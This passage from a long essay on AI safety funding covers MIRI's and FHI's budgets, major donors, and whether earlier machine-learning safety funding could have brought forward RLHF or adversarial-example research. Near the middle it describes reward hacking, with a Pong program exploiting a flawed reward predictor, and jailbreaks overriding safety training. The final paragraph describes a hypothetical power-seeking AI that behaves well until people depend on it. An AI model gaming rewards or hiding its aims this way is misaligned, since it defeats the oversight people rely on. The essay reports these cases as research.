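Farquhar also warned that funding might collapse in 2018, when the FLI grants and some of FHI's own grants ran out. Funding did not collapse, because by then Open Philanthropy was giving much larger sums. In March 2017 it committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. The annual $10 million was almost as much as Farquhar expected the whole field to spend in 2017, and eight times the annual amount Open Philanthropy began giving MIRI that autumn. The grant, which came with a board seat for Karnofsky,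 was for OpenAI in general, so only part of it can have paid for safety research. Counting all of it as safety funding would reduce MIRI's share for 2017 from 20% to 10%.

The same year, Open Philanthropy began funding safety research by university machine-learning groups, including Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal and researchers at Stanford and Berkeley. It later became a major funder of new non-profits such as Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI systems that people cannot fully trust. By the end of 2024 it had given about $336 million to AI safety. MIRI received $15.9 million of this, or about 5%, according to its own list of contributors.

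Jaan Tallinn's giving changed in a similar way. He is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started making grants in 2019 and soon became the second-largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It gave about $30 million to the field in 2023. Recipients that year included AI Impacts, a centre for research on AI governance and a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. The fund has given MIRI $3.4 million, roughly 6% of its total AI safety spending by about the same time. Tallinn was now mostly funding groups other than MIRI. He may have valued MIRI as much as ever, but he had dozens of groups to choose from, compared with very few in 2011.

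When machine-learning safety groups appeared and asked for money, at least one of the two main early donors funded them, which weakens the idea that the early donors had a fixed preference for mathematics. Thiel can't be compared in this way because he seems to have stopped giving to MIRI in 2015.

### Why MIRI's budget kept growing

MIRI spent eight times as much in 2020 as in 2014, partly because each general grant from Open Philanthropy was larger than the last, apart from a smaller top-up in 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records that top-up as $2,652,500 over two years, in addition to the 2017 grant. Together the two grants came to about $2.6 million a year, roughly 43% of MIRI's spending in 2019. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave a further $7,703,750, its largest grant to MIRI.

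Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons of the 2019 grant much as it had in earlier accounts, and that the amount came from the combined judgments of a committee on effective altruism organisations. It published no new technical review of MIRI's mathematics. The advisers' unfavourable opinion of 2016 therefore had little lasting effect on the amount, and shared membership of the effective altruism movement seems to have mattered more. The five grants that Open Philanthropy lists for MIRI, including one of $150,000 for retraining people in AI safety, total $14.8 million. That is almost all of the $15.9 million in MIRI's own list, so Open Philanthropy cannot have given MIRI much since 2020.

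Donors from cryptocurrency gave even more. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous investor in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, first among its largest contributors, ahead of Open Philanthropy. The investor gave in 2018 and again in 2021, when the gift was worth about $15.6 million. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also gave about $4 million in 2021. Together they gave about three quarters of the $25.8 million MIRI received in contributions that year, which was more than it received from 2010 to 2019 combined.

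MIRI therefore relied on a few donors as much in 2021 as in 2007, but they were mostly different people. It is unknown whether the anonymous investor belonged to the original group. Luck also accounted for much of the gifts' size, because cryptocurrency prices had risen enormously. FLI received $665 million in cryptocurrency that year, far more than any other sum in the field.

Because of the 2021 gifts, MIRI's later spending is a poor guide to what donors thought in those years. Between 2022 and 2024 MIRI spent $18.7 million and received only $3.4 million in contributions. The $595,907 it received in 2024 was the lowest contributions figure in any filing since 2010. MIRI had not tried hard to raise more, however, and ran no formal fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2024. It told supporters this was because it already had enough money and had reduced its plans for alignment research.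 Its net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $12.4 million at the end of 2025.

### What MIRI did with the money

In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, partly because they might help others build more capable AI. In its newest programme, it was looking for ways to build AI systems that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to ordinary deep learning. This work needed programmers as well as mathematicians.

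MIRI's tax filings list its best-paid staff, which gives some idea of how the institute changed. Edward Kmett, a programmer known for his work on the Haskell language, was the highest-paid employee from 2018 to 2021. He earned $1.65 million over those four years, about as much as the whole institute spent in 2015. Several of the next-highest earners were also engineers. Evan Hubinger, who appears in the filings for 2020 to 2022, studied the machine learning question of how a trained network might acquire goals that its designers did not intend.

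The table therefore overstates spending on agent foundations after 2017, perhaps by a lot. If agent foundations had kept all of MIRI's 2017 budget of $2.1 million and the other programmes had taken all the growth, agent foundations would have received about 5% of the field's money in 2019, a third of the share the table shows. MIRI published no split for those years, and outsiders couldn't judge the private work, so the true share could lie anywhere between those two figures.

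Higher pay also accounts for some of the growth. Soares earned $70,000 in 2016 and $236,614 in 2024, and Fallenstein earned $144,000 in 2019 and $239,947 in 2024. A dollar of MIRI's budget bought considerably less research time in 2024 than when the agenda was new.

In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that its leaders would no longer make the private programme their main effort because it had made too little progress. MIRI spent the next two years reconsidering its strategy. Scott Garrabrant and a few colleagues meanwhile continued to publish on agent foundations, so the part of MIRI's research that the 2016 advisers had criticised outlasted the programme meant to bring it closer to practice.

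At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that it would focus on policy and public communication. Its leaders had come to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before companies built superintelligent AI, and that governments would have to stop those companies. The agent foundations team left MIRI later that year. Team member Abram Demski kept working on tiling agents, and *Understanding Trust* appeared in 2025.

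The audited accounts show how MIRI's spending changed between the two years.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| Management and fundraising | $1.47 million | $2.09 million |
| Total | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |

MIRI spent $250 on advertising in 2024 and $350,309 in 2025, the year Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a warning about AI for general readers. The $1.76 million for research is not mainly for mathematics either, since the research staff MIRI planned to hire for 2025 were specialists in technical governance, which includes how countries could check that others were keeping an agreement to limit AI. MIRI's spending no longer matches the notes to its accounts, which still describe its method as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

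MIRI's total spending was close to its peak in 2025, but its spending on agent foundations had fallen to little or nothing. The last two rows of the first table therefore don't show spending on agent foundations.

### FHI's closure

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, a few months after MIRI changed course. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI had grown into one of the field's larger institutes, and several of its researchers had already left to start their own groups. Stuart Armstrong co-founded the company Aligned AI, and Owain Evans started a group in Berkeley that studies language models.

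FHI's closure had little effect on agent foundations because FHI had always worked mostly on strategy. But by the end of 2024, the two institutes that had made up nearly the whole field ten years earlier had both stopped doing technical alignment research.

### Researchers and papers

Counting researchers instead of money gives a different picture of the early years, because academics and theorists cost less than staff at companies. In 2014 MIRI had three of the five technical researchers at the two institutes. At the end of 2016 it had seven. Farquhar thought Google DeepMind had three or four, most of whom had only just arrived, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. MIRI therefore still employed more than half of the researchers in these groups, though it had only 27% of the money. Counting only the four MIRI researchers outside its machine-learning agenda, its share was about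 a third. Including the academics on FLI grants would lower both shares.

By 2022 about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety. By 2025 about 620 did, at 68 organisations, including about 50 people at the UK government's AI Security Institute and about 40 at Anthropic. Three organisations devoted to agent foundations employed eight people between them, just over 1% of the total.

These figures come from public information about organisations, and they contain errors. A researcher at Russell's centre thought it had about 18 technical staff, but the count listed ten. Theorists are especially easy to miss because many work alone on small grants, and people whose relevant research goes by another name are not counted. Even if 20 independent researchers were working on agent foundations, the share would still be under 5%, though the absolute number would be several times what it was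 in 2014.

The best source for papers is *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), a survey by Arb Research that sorts links to papers and blog posts from December 2024 to November 2025 into research agendas. Its compilers say they spent only about two hours on each agenda. The totals below are counts of the outputs the survey lists, about 826 in all.

| Type of research | Outputs | Share |
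|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations and tiling agents | 14 | 2% |
| Corrigibility and ontology identification | 35 | 4% |
| Other theory | 16 | 2% |
| Interpretability (how trained models work inside) | 202 | 24% |
| Tests of what models can and will do | 183 | 22% |
| Everything else | 376 | 46% |

The first row matches agent foundations most closely. The second covers problems that were also in MIRI's 2014 agenda, though people now approach them differently. For example, researchers working on natural abstractions study whether different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. If they do, an AI may share our concept of a tree or a person without anyone having to define it. These two rows total 6%, and all theory totals 8%.

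Some items belong to more than one agenda, and the survey has mistakes. One researcher pointed out that three titles listed for their group did not exist, although the links were correct. Errors like this affect individual entries much more than the proportions.

The first row has 14 outputs, the same as the number of technical papers and reports that MIRI listed for 2014. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the first row includes blog posts, while MIRI's list covers a single institute and includes a few papers on other subjects. Still, agent foundations seems about as productive now as it was then, though the field around it has grown enormously. A count of papers for 2018 to 2020 would be misleading because MIRI was keeping most of its new work private.

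### Who pays for alignment theory now

No one knows exactly how much money goes to alignment theory. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an earlier edition of the same survey, aimed to show funders what already had support and how much, but its compilers found this hard. The 2025 edition gives no sums. The estimate that follows is therefore based on headcounts.

The survey's compilers guessed how many people work on each of eight theoretical agendas, usually as a range such as one to ten. The guesses add up to between 14 and 73 people, or 2% to 12% of the field's technical staff. One of the eight is the learning-theoretic agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, whose draft was among the papers in the 2016 review. She wants a mathematical theory that covers both humans and the AI systems they would want. Another is research on proofs that a training method will produce a safe system given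 enough data and computing power. The compilers gave no figure for agent foundations in the narrow sense.

If we assume that each person costs $200,000 a year, theory as a whole receives between $3 million and $15 million a year. The eight people at the three agent foundations organisations would cost $1.6 million, about what MIRI spent in 2015. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, spent $8.2 million in 2024. That was more than MIRI's total spending that year and two and a half times its research spending.

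The money comes from both old and new funders. Kosoy's research has support from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The AI Security Institute also pays for the work on proofs about training methods, which involves five to ten people. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is smaller and gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, gives independent researchers grants of typically about $25,000. Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022, its fund set aside $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University, more than FLI had given to agent foundations in its first round.

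Government money makes alignment theory less dependent on one circle of donors than it was in 2014. The government funders have no history with MIRI, and they chose problems closer to areas of computer science such as complexity theory than to the paradoxes of self-trust that MIRI's first researchers worked on.

The largest private funder's preferences are also far easier to see than those of the early donors. Open Philanthropy (2025) published an open call for technical safety research that described 21 areas, starred its favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for some of the others. The first starred area was jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. No comparable document exists from Thiel or Tallinn, so there is better written evidence of donors steering the field toward machine learning than toward mathematics.

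## What a different research portfolio could have achieved

Even if MIRI's donors had preferred machine-learning safety in 2014 and 2015, they would have had little money to redirect. MIRI spent $2.6 million over those two years, less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by the end of 2024. Half of MIRI's spending, $1.3 million, would have paid for about seven grants to machine-learning researchers at the average size of FLI's 37 awards in 2015, about $181,000.

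### How far the estimate moves

The figure of seven depends on assumptions that are easy to dispute. Perhaps only two thirds of MIRI's budget paid for technical research, in which case halving that research would have freed about $870,000. FLI's awards were unusually small, at about $60,000 a year, and a project with a graduate student and some of a supervisor's time might well have cost $100,000 a year. Finally, researchers would have done some of the work anyway. Open Philanthropy judged nine of the 37 FLI projects both promising enough for it to fund and unlikely to have happened otherwise.

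| Assumption | Money moved | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Half of MIRI's spending, at FLI's average award | $1.3 million | 7 |
| All of MIRI's spending | $2.6 million | 14 |
| Half of its technical research only | $870,000 | 5 |
| Half of its spending, at $100,000 a year for three years | $1.3 million | 4 |
| Half of its spending, counting only promising projects that needed the money | $1.3 million | 2 |
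| The last three assumptions combined | $870,000 | fewer than 1 |

FLI's grantees published slightly more than one peer-reviewed paper per project in the first year and a half. At that rate, seven awards would have produced about eight papers in the same time.

Agent foundations might have lost little too. In 2016, MIRI had enough in reserve to lose $1.3 million in gifts without cutting salaries, though it would then have had only seven or eight months' spending in the bank. If it had employed fewer people instead, it would probably have gone without some of its recent hires. One of these was Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote "Logical Induction" and led MIRI's machine-learning programme, so the field could also have lost some machine-learning research.

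### Learning from human preferences

The most useful test of what early machine-learning projects could have achieved is a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in June 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how they trained programs to pursue goals that nobody had written down.

Christiano and his colleagues started from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A programmer normally writes the rule that calculates the reward. That works for a game with a score, but a rule for scrambling an egg is hard to write, and a program may satisfy a simple rule in ways its owner dislikes. The researchers replaced the rule with a person's choices, in a loop of four steps.

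1. The program acts, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour that the person prefers.
4. The program practises to earn high predicted scores, which produces new behaviour for the person to compare.

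The reward predictor needs a way to turn choices into scores. Write R(A) for the total score it gives clip A. It then estimates the probability that a person prefers A to B as:

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the estimated chance that the person picks A is 73%. If the person picks B instead, training lowers A's score and raises B's, with a larger correction the more confident the wrong estimate was. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts who will win. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the estimate in this example to 71% and caps any estimate at 95%.

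Because the predictor stands in for the person, people had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. On eight simulated robot tasks, programs trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched programs that learned from the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, the human-taught program beat one trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking. In Qbert, the human-taught program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

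The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, although it was unclear how to write a reward for a backflip. For an Atari game, they estimated that computing cost about $25 and human judgement, at the US minimum wage, about $36.

The experiments also showed how such training can go wrong. In some tests, the researchers replaced the person with software that always preferred the higher-scoring clip. When the software supplied all its comparisons at the start, one program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, and played the same rally endlessly. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward, and the program exploited the gap. *Concrete Problems* had described this as reward hacking the year before. The experiments let researchers observe it and test a remedy, which was to keep collecting comparisons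 as the program's behaviour changed.

### How much sooner it could have come

The basic idea predates 2017. Christiano and his colleagues said that they followed the approach Riad Akrour and colleagues had published in 2012 and 2014, and chose what to ask people much as Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli had in 2012. The formula Christiano's group used to predict choices dates from 1952. But the earlier researchers had worked on much simpler tasks, and Wilson's group had tested its method on simulated answers. The 2017 work was new in its scale, which relied on recent tools.

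| Ingredient | Year |
|---|---|
| Formula for predicting choices between pairs | 1952 |
| Learning goals from people's rankings of behaviour | 2011–2012 |
| Physics simulator for the robot tasks | 2012 |
| Standard collection of Atari games | 2013 |
| Deep networks that learn Atari games | 2013 |
| Learning algorithm used for the robots | 2015 |
| Learning algorithm used for Atari | 2016 |

The last two matter most. The reward predictor changes as people answer more questions, so the program's goal keeps changing too. The researchers chose a family of algorithms that handles this well, and the versions they used appeared in 2015 and 2016. The robot experiments could therefore have come about two years earlier at best, and the Atari experiments about one year earlier. A team in 2014 could have tried the first Atari algorithm, but it was less suitable, and the field was only about a year old.

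The $1.3 million in the estimate above would have covered such a team. At Farquhar's $300,000 a year per researcher, six researchers working on the project for half a year each would have cost $900,000. But six people with the right skills might not have taken the job from a small charity.

A head start of a year or two might also have gone to waste, because the method would still have had to wait for better language models. It became important when companies applied it to these models as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano tried it on language models in mid-2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, one participant said that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF had not worked well even with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language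 model of 2020. They had expected some of these methods to work on models about 100 times smaller than the ones they turned out to need, and thought that researchers could have waited.

Participants in that discussion also argued about whether anyone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought somebody certainly would have eventually. A critic replied that by the time ChatGPT came out, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own version except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly and which another commenter guessed had been trained without RLHF. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF.

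This disagreement affects the case for funding machine-learning safety early. If RLHF was hard to replace, donors who paid for it early could have changed a great deal, but some of that change would have been the faster progress in AI capabilities that Ngo objects to. If companies would soon have developed it anyway, the donors would have done little good or harm.

### Adversarial examples

The wider field made a second discovery in these years without help from AI safety donors. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that a change too small for people to see can make an image classifier give a completely different answer. The altered images tended to fool other networks too, including some trained on different pictures. The paper called these images "adversarial examples".

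A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such examples arise because neural networks are too close to linear, meaning that they largely add up their inputs after multiplying each by a weight. Imagine a classifier that adds up 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that pushes the total towards the wrong answer changes each term by only 0.0001, but it moves the total by 10, which is easily enough to change the answer. They used this to generate adversarial images quickly, and found that training a network on them reduced its errors on handwritten digits.

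All three researchers worked at Google. The dedicated safety field had no machine-learning projects in 2013, so its donors cannot have paid for the original discovery either. Yet the problem resembled one of MIRI's own. The 2014 agenda, which Open Philanthropy lists as *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, called for agents that behave as intended in situations their programmers never envisioned. Image classifiers were already failing to do this, and anyone with a graphics card could study the failures.

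A donor who saw the connection in 2014 could have paid for a project on it a year before FLI funded Fuxin Li's. This probably would not have changed much. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes more than a decade of research on attacks, defences and explanations, and the problem in its title remains for a common type of image network. One or two more projects would probably not have solved a problem that has lasted through that much work. Adversarial examples are therefore a clear case of valuable research in which early safety money was replaceable and unlikely to be decisive.

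### What a donor could have known in 2014

Much of the case against the early donors relies on hindsight, but some of the relevant facts were public at the time. By the end of 2013, deep networks had transformed image recognition, learned to play Atari games and proved vulnerable to tiny changes in their inputs. Akrour's and Wilson's groups had published methods for learning from human judgements, and Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in Texas had been training programs on people's feedback since 2009. A donor could have found all of this by hiring a machine-learning student to read the literature for a month.

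These researchers presented their work as a way to teach robots, so a donor would have had to recognize its relevance to superintelligent machines on their own. Christiano's first article on the idea appeared in 2015. Choosing the right project would have been even harder. In its 2015 round, FLI had nearly 300 applications and expert reviewers to help it choose, and arguably one of its 37 awards, $50,000 to Christiano, led toward RLHF. If the early donors had picked seven of those 37 projects at random, they would have had a 19% chance of including his.

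Some of the best opportunities did not exist yet. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, listed 39 practical projects. They included training AI models to deceive so that researchers can learn to detect deception, and building filters against jailbreaks. For years before that, according to the charity's summary, AI safety work mostly meant theorising or persuading others to care, with little feedback on whether it helped. Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic, which gives him a large financial interest in the company and may affect how highly he rates the kind of work that AI companies do. But most of these projects plainly require a capable language model to experiment on, and no donor could have bought one in 2014.

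So one could fault a reasonable donor in 2014 for not looking, but it is much harder to fault them for failing to fund the particular research that later succeeded.

### Reputation and recruitment

The early money also affected who joined the field and what outsiders thought of it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with publicising and sharpening the problem of giving machines the right values, and with inspiring or helping other researchers.

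Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's way of talking about the problem had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of it, and that some avoided safety research for fear that colleagues would associate them with MIRI. Its staff had seen unprofessional behaviour that could also put researchers off. Nobody has measured how many stayed away. Losing one established scientist might have mattered more than several of the awards in the table above, because professors train students.

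The 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives some indication of what the early institutes contributed. To explain why misaligned goals are a concern, it cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems*. It cites no paper by MIRI. But Christiano, its lead author, had taken part in MIRI's first workshop in 2012, and the people who read drafts included Laurent Orseau, who had worked with FHI on interruptions, and Owain Evans, an FLI grantee at Oxford. The institutes supplied an argument and some of the people, while MIRI's theorems played no visible part. Christiano might have come to the subject without MIRI, so it is uncertain how much credit MIRI deserves.

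Moving half of MIRI's budget in 2014 would have done little to repair its reputation, because Yudkowsky had written most of the essays behind that reputation years earlier. Donors could have done more by funding a second, more conventional group. Russell's centre at Berkeley began in 2016 with about $1.1 million a year, so $1.3 million would have covered its first 14 months. If Russell had been willing to start two years sooner, funding his centre might have been a better use of the money than seven separate projects. It could have recruited students before the 2015 open letter made the subject respectable, although the subject's lack of respectability might have made some of them hesitate.

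### The case that theory got too little

Some people instead think that agent foundations deserved more money. Part of their case is that other people were less likely to do this work anyway, which Dewey also counted in favour of HRAD. Suppose a donor is choosing between two projects that cost the same. A project on the reliability of image classifiers would be worth 10 units, but there is a 90% chance that somebody else will do it in time. A project on logical uncertainty would be worth only 3, with a 20% chance that somebody else will do it. Funding the first would add 1 unit on average, and funding the second would add 2.4.

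Adversarial examples fit the first description well, since Google's researchers studied them unprompted. Preference learning fits it partly, because OpenAI and DeepMind paid for the 2017 experiments. Companies have commercial reasons to fix faults in their products and fewer reasons to pay for theories about systems that don't exist. But the argument fails in this example if the theory is worth less than 1.25 units, because the classifier project then becomes the better choice, and the critics' main complaint was about the theory's value.

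Another argument is that a field should prepare for several possible futures. MIRI's research assumed that people would need a principled theory of reasoning, while most other safety research assumed that they could manage without one. If nobody knows which assumption is right, it makes sense to fund both. How much each should get depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that each doubling of the money for an approach adds the same benefit if that approach turns out to be the one that matters. If the probability that theory matters is p, the expected benefit of the last dollar spent on theory is proportional to p divided by the theory budget, and that of the last dollar spent on everything else is proportional to (1 − p) divided by the rest. The best split makes these equal, which means giving theory a share p of the money.

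Dewey put the chance that mature HRAD would significantly help at about 10%. If p is 10%, theory should have received about a tenth of the money. On this model, agent foundations had far too much in 2014, when it received between a third and a half of all dedicated spending and at least 80% of the technical part. It had too little by 2025, when the three organisations devoted to it employed about 1% of technical safety staff. If p were 40%, the overall split in 2014 would have been about right, and the 2025 share would have been far too small.

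The model's main weakness is that it treats each year separately. Theorists can work before advanced systems exist, while many experiments have to wait for them, so it can be sensible to fund theory first. A donor who planned to give $100 million over 20 years, with a tenth for theory, could have spent the entire $2.6 million on MIRI in 2014 and 2015 and stayed well within the plan. This justifies the early spending only if the donor later funds other work, as Tallinn did.

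MIRI could also have used only a limited amount of additional money. Soares told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would spend no more time on fundraising. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight people in supporting roles. He wanted to put anything beyond it into prizes for solving open problems, up to about $5 million. MIRI's spending reached $3.66 million in 2018, so by its own standard any shortage of research money was small and lasted a few years.

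Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI increased the total number of thoughtful safety researchers and generally did not draw them away from places where they would have done more good, such as the leading AI laboratories. If MIRI's mathematicians would never have worked on neural networks, employing them took nobody away from machine-learning safety. The evidence for this is mixed. Nearly half of MIRI's researchers turned to machine learning in 2016, and Christiano had already made the same move, so the two kinds of researcher were not entirely separate. The argument is also relevant only to whether MIRI absorbed talent, not to where the money should have gone. Even if all of MIRI's researchers would otherwise have left the field, their salaries could have paid other people, and FLI was turning down seven in eight applicants at the time.

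### Dewey's expectations and the record

Later events partly test the predictions in Dewey's 2017 assessment of HRAD. As he expected, learning from people did apply to early advanced AI systems, and researchers are still refining the technique. *SP3O* (2026), for example, presents an algorithm that relies on people's preferences between short segments of behaviour, as in 2017, but does without the separate reward predictor. One new algorithm is little evidence of what companies use. Much of Dewey's credence in HRAD depended on advanced AI being quite unlike the systems of 2017, but so far advanced AI has consisted of larger neural networks.

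His hope that systems trained this way would become cautious in unfamiliar situations has been less well borne out. Jailbreaks are unfamiliar situations designed on purpose, and language models often respond to them by doing what they were trained not to do. Anthropic is one of the companies most committed to training on feedback, but in 2025 it was adding separate classifiers to block jailbreaks, so it did not consider that training sufficient protection. Jailbreaks resemble adversarial examples, which also work by finding inputs that training did not cover. Karnofsky called the science of making AI safer immature and told 80,000 Hours that "we have not really figured out how to make them safer".

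Dewey had also expected that if a deeper theory was needed, weaker systems would fail first and reveal the need. Weaker systems have often failed, but developers have mostly responded with more training, filters and tests, and very few researchers have returned to theory. Either the failures did not require a theory of reasoning to fix, or researchers have not recognised that they did. Dewey had allowed for the second possibility. He valued bringing more researchers into the field partly because he was unsure how people who were not thinking about the alignment of advanced AI would respond to such failures.

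The hardest part of his forecast to check concerns systems that behave well only until they no longer need to. In the same interview, Karnofsky said that an AI that wanted power might do best by doing nothing wrong at all, because people would keep giving it more responsibility until they depended on it. Neither more training on human feedback nor a good record in tests would expose such a system. MIRI's researchers had made much the same argument in 2014 as a reason to start with theory. Twelve years of experience with weaker systems cannot refute that argument, but it can't support starting with theory either, because nobody has yet turned the theory into a method for detecting or preventing this behaviour in a working system.
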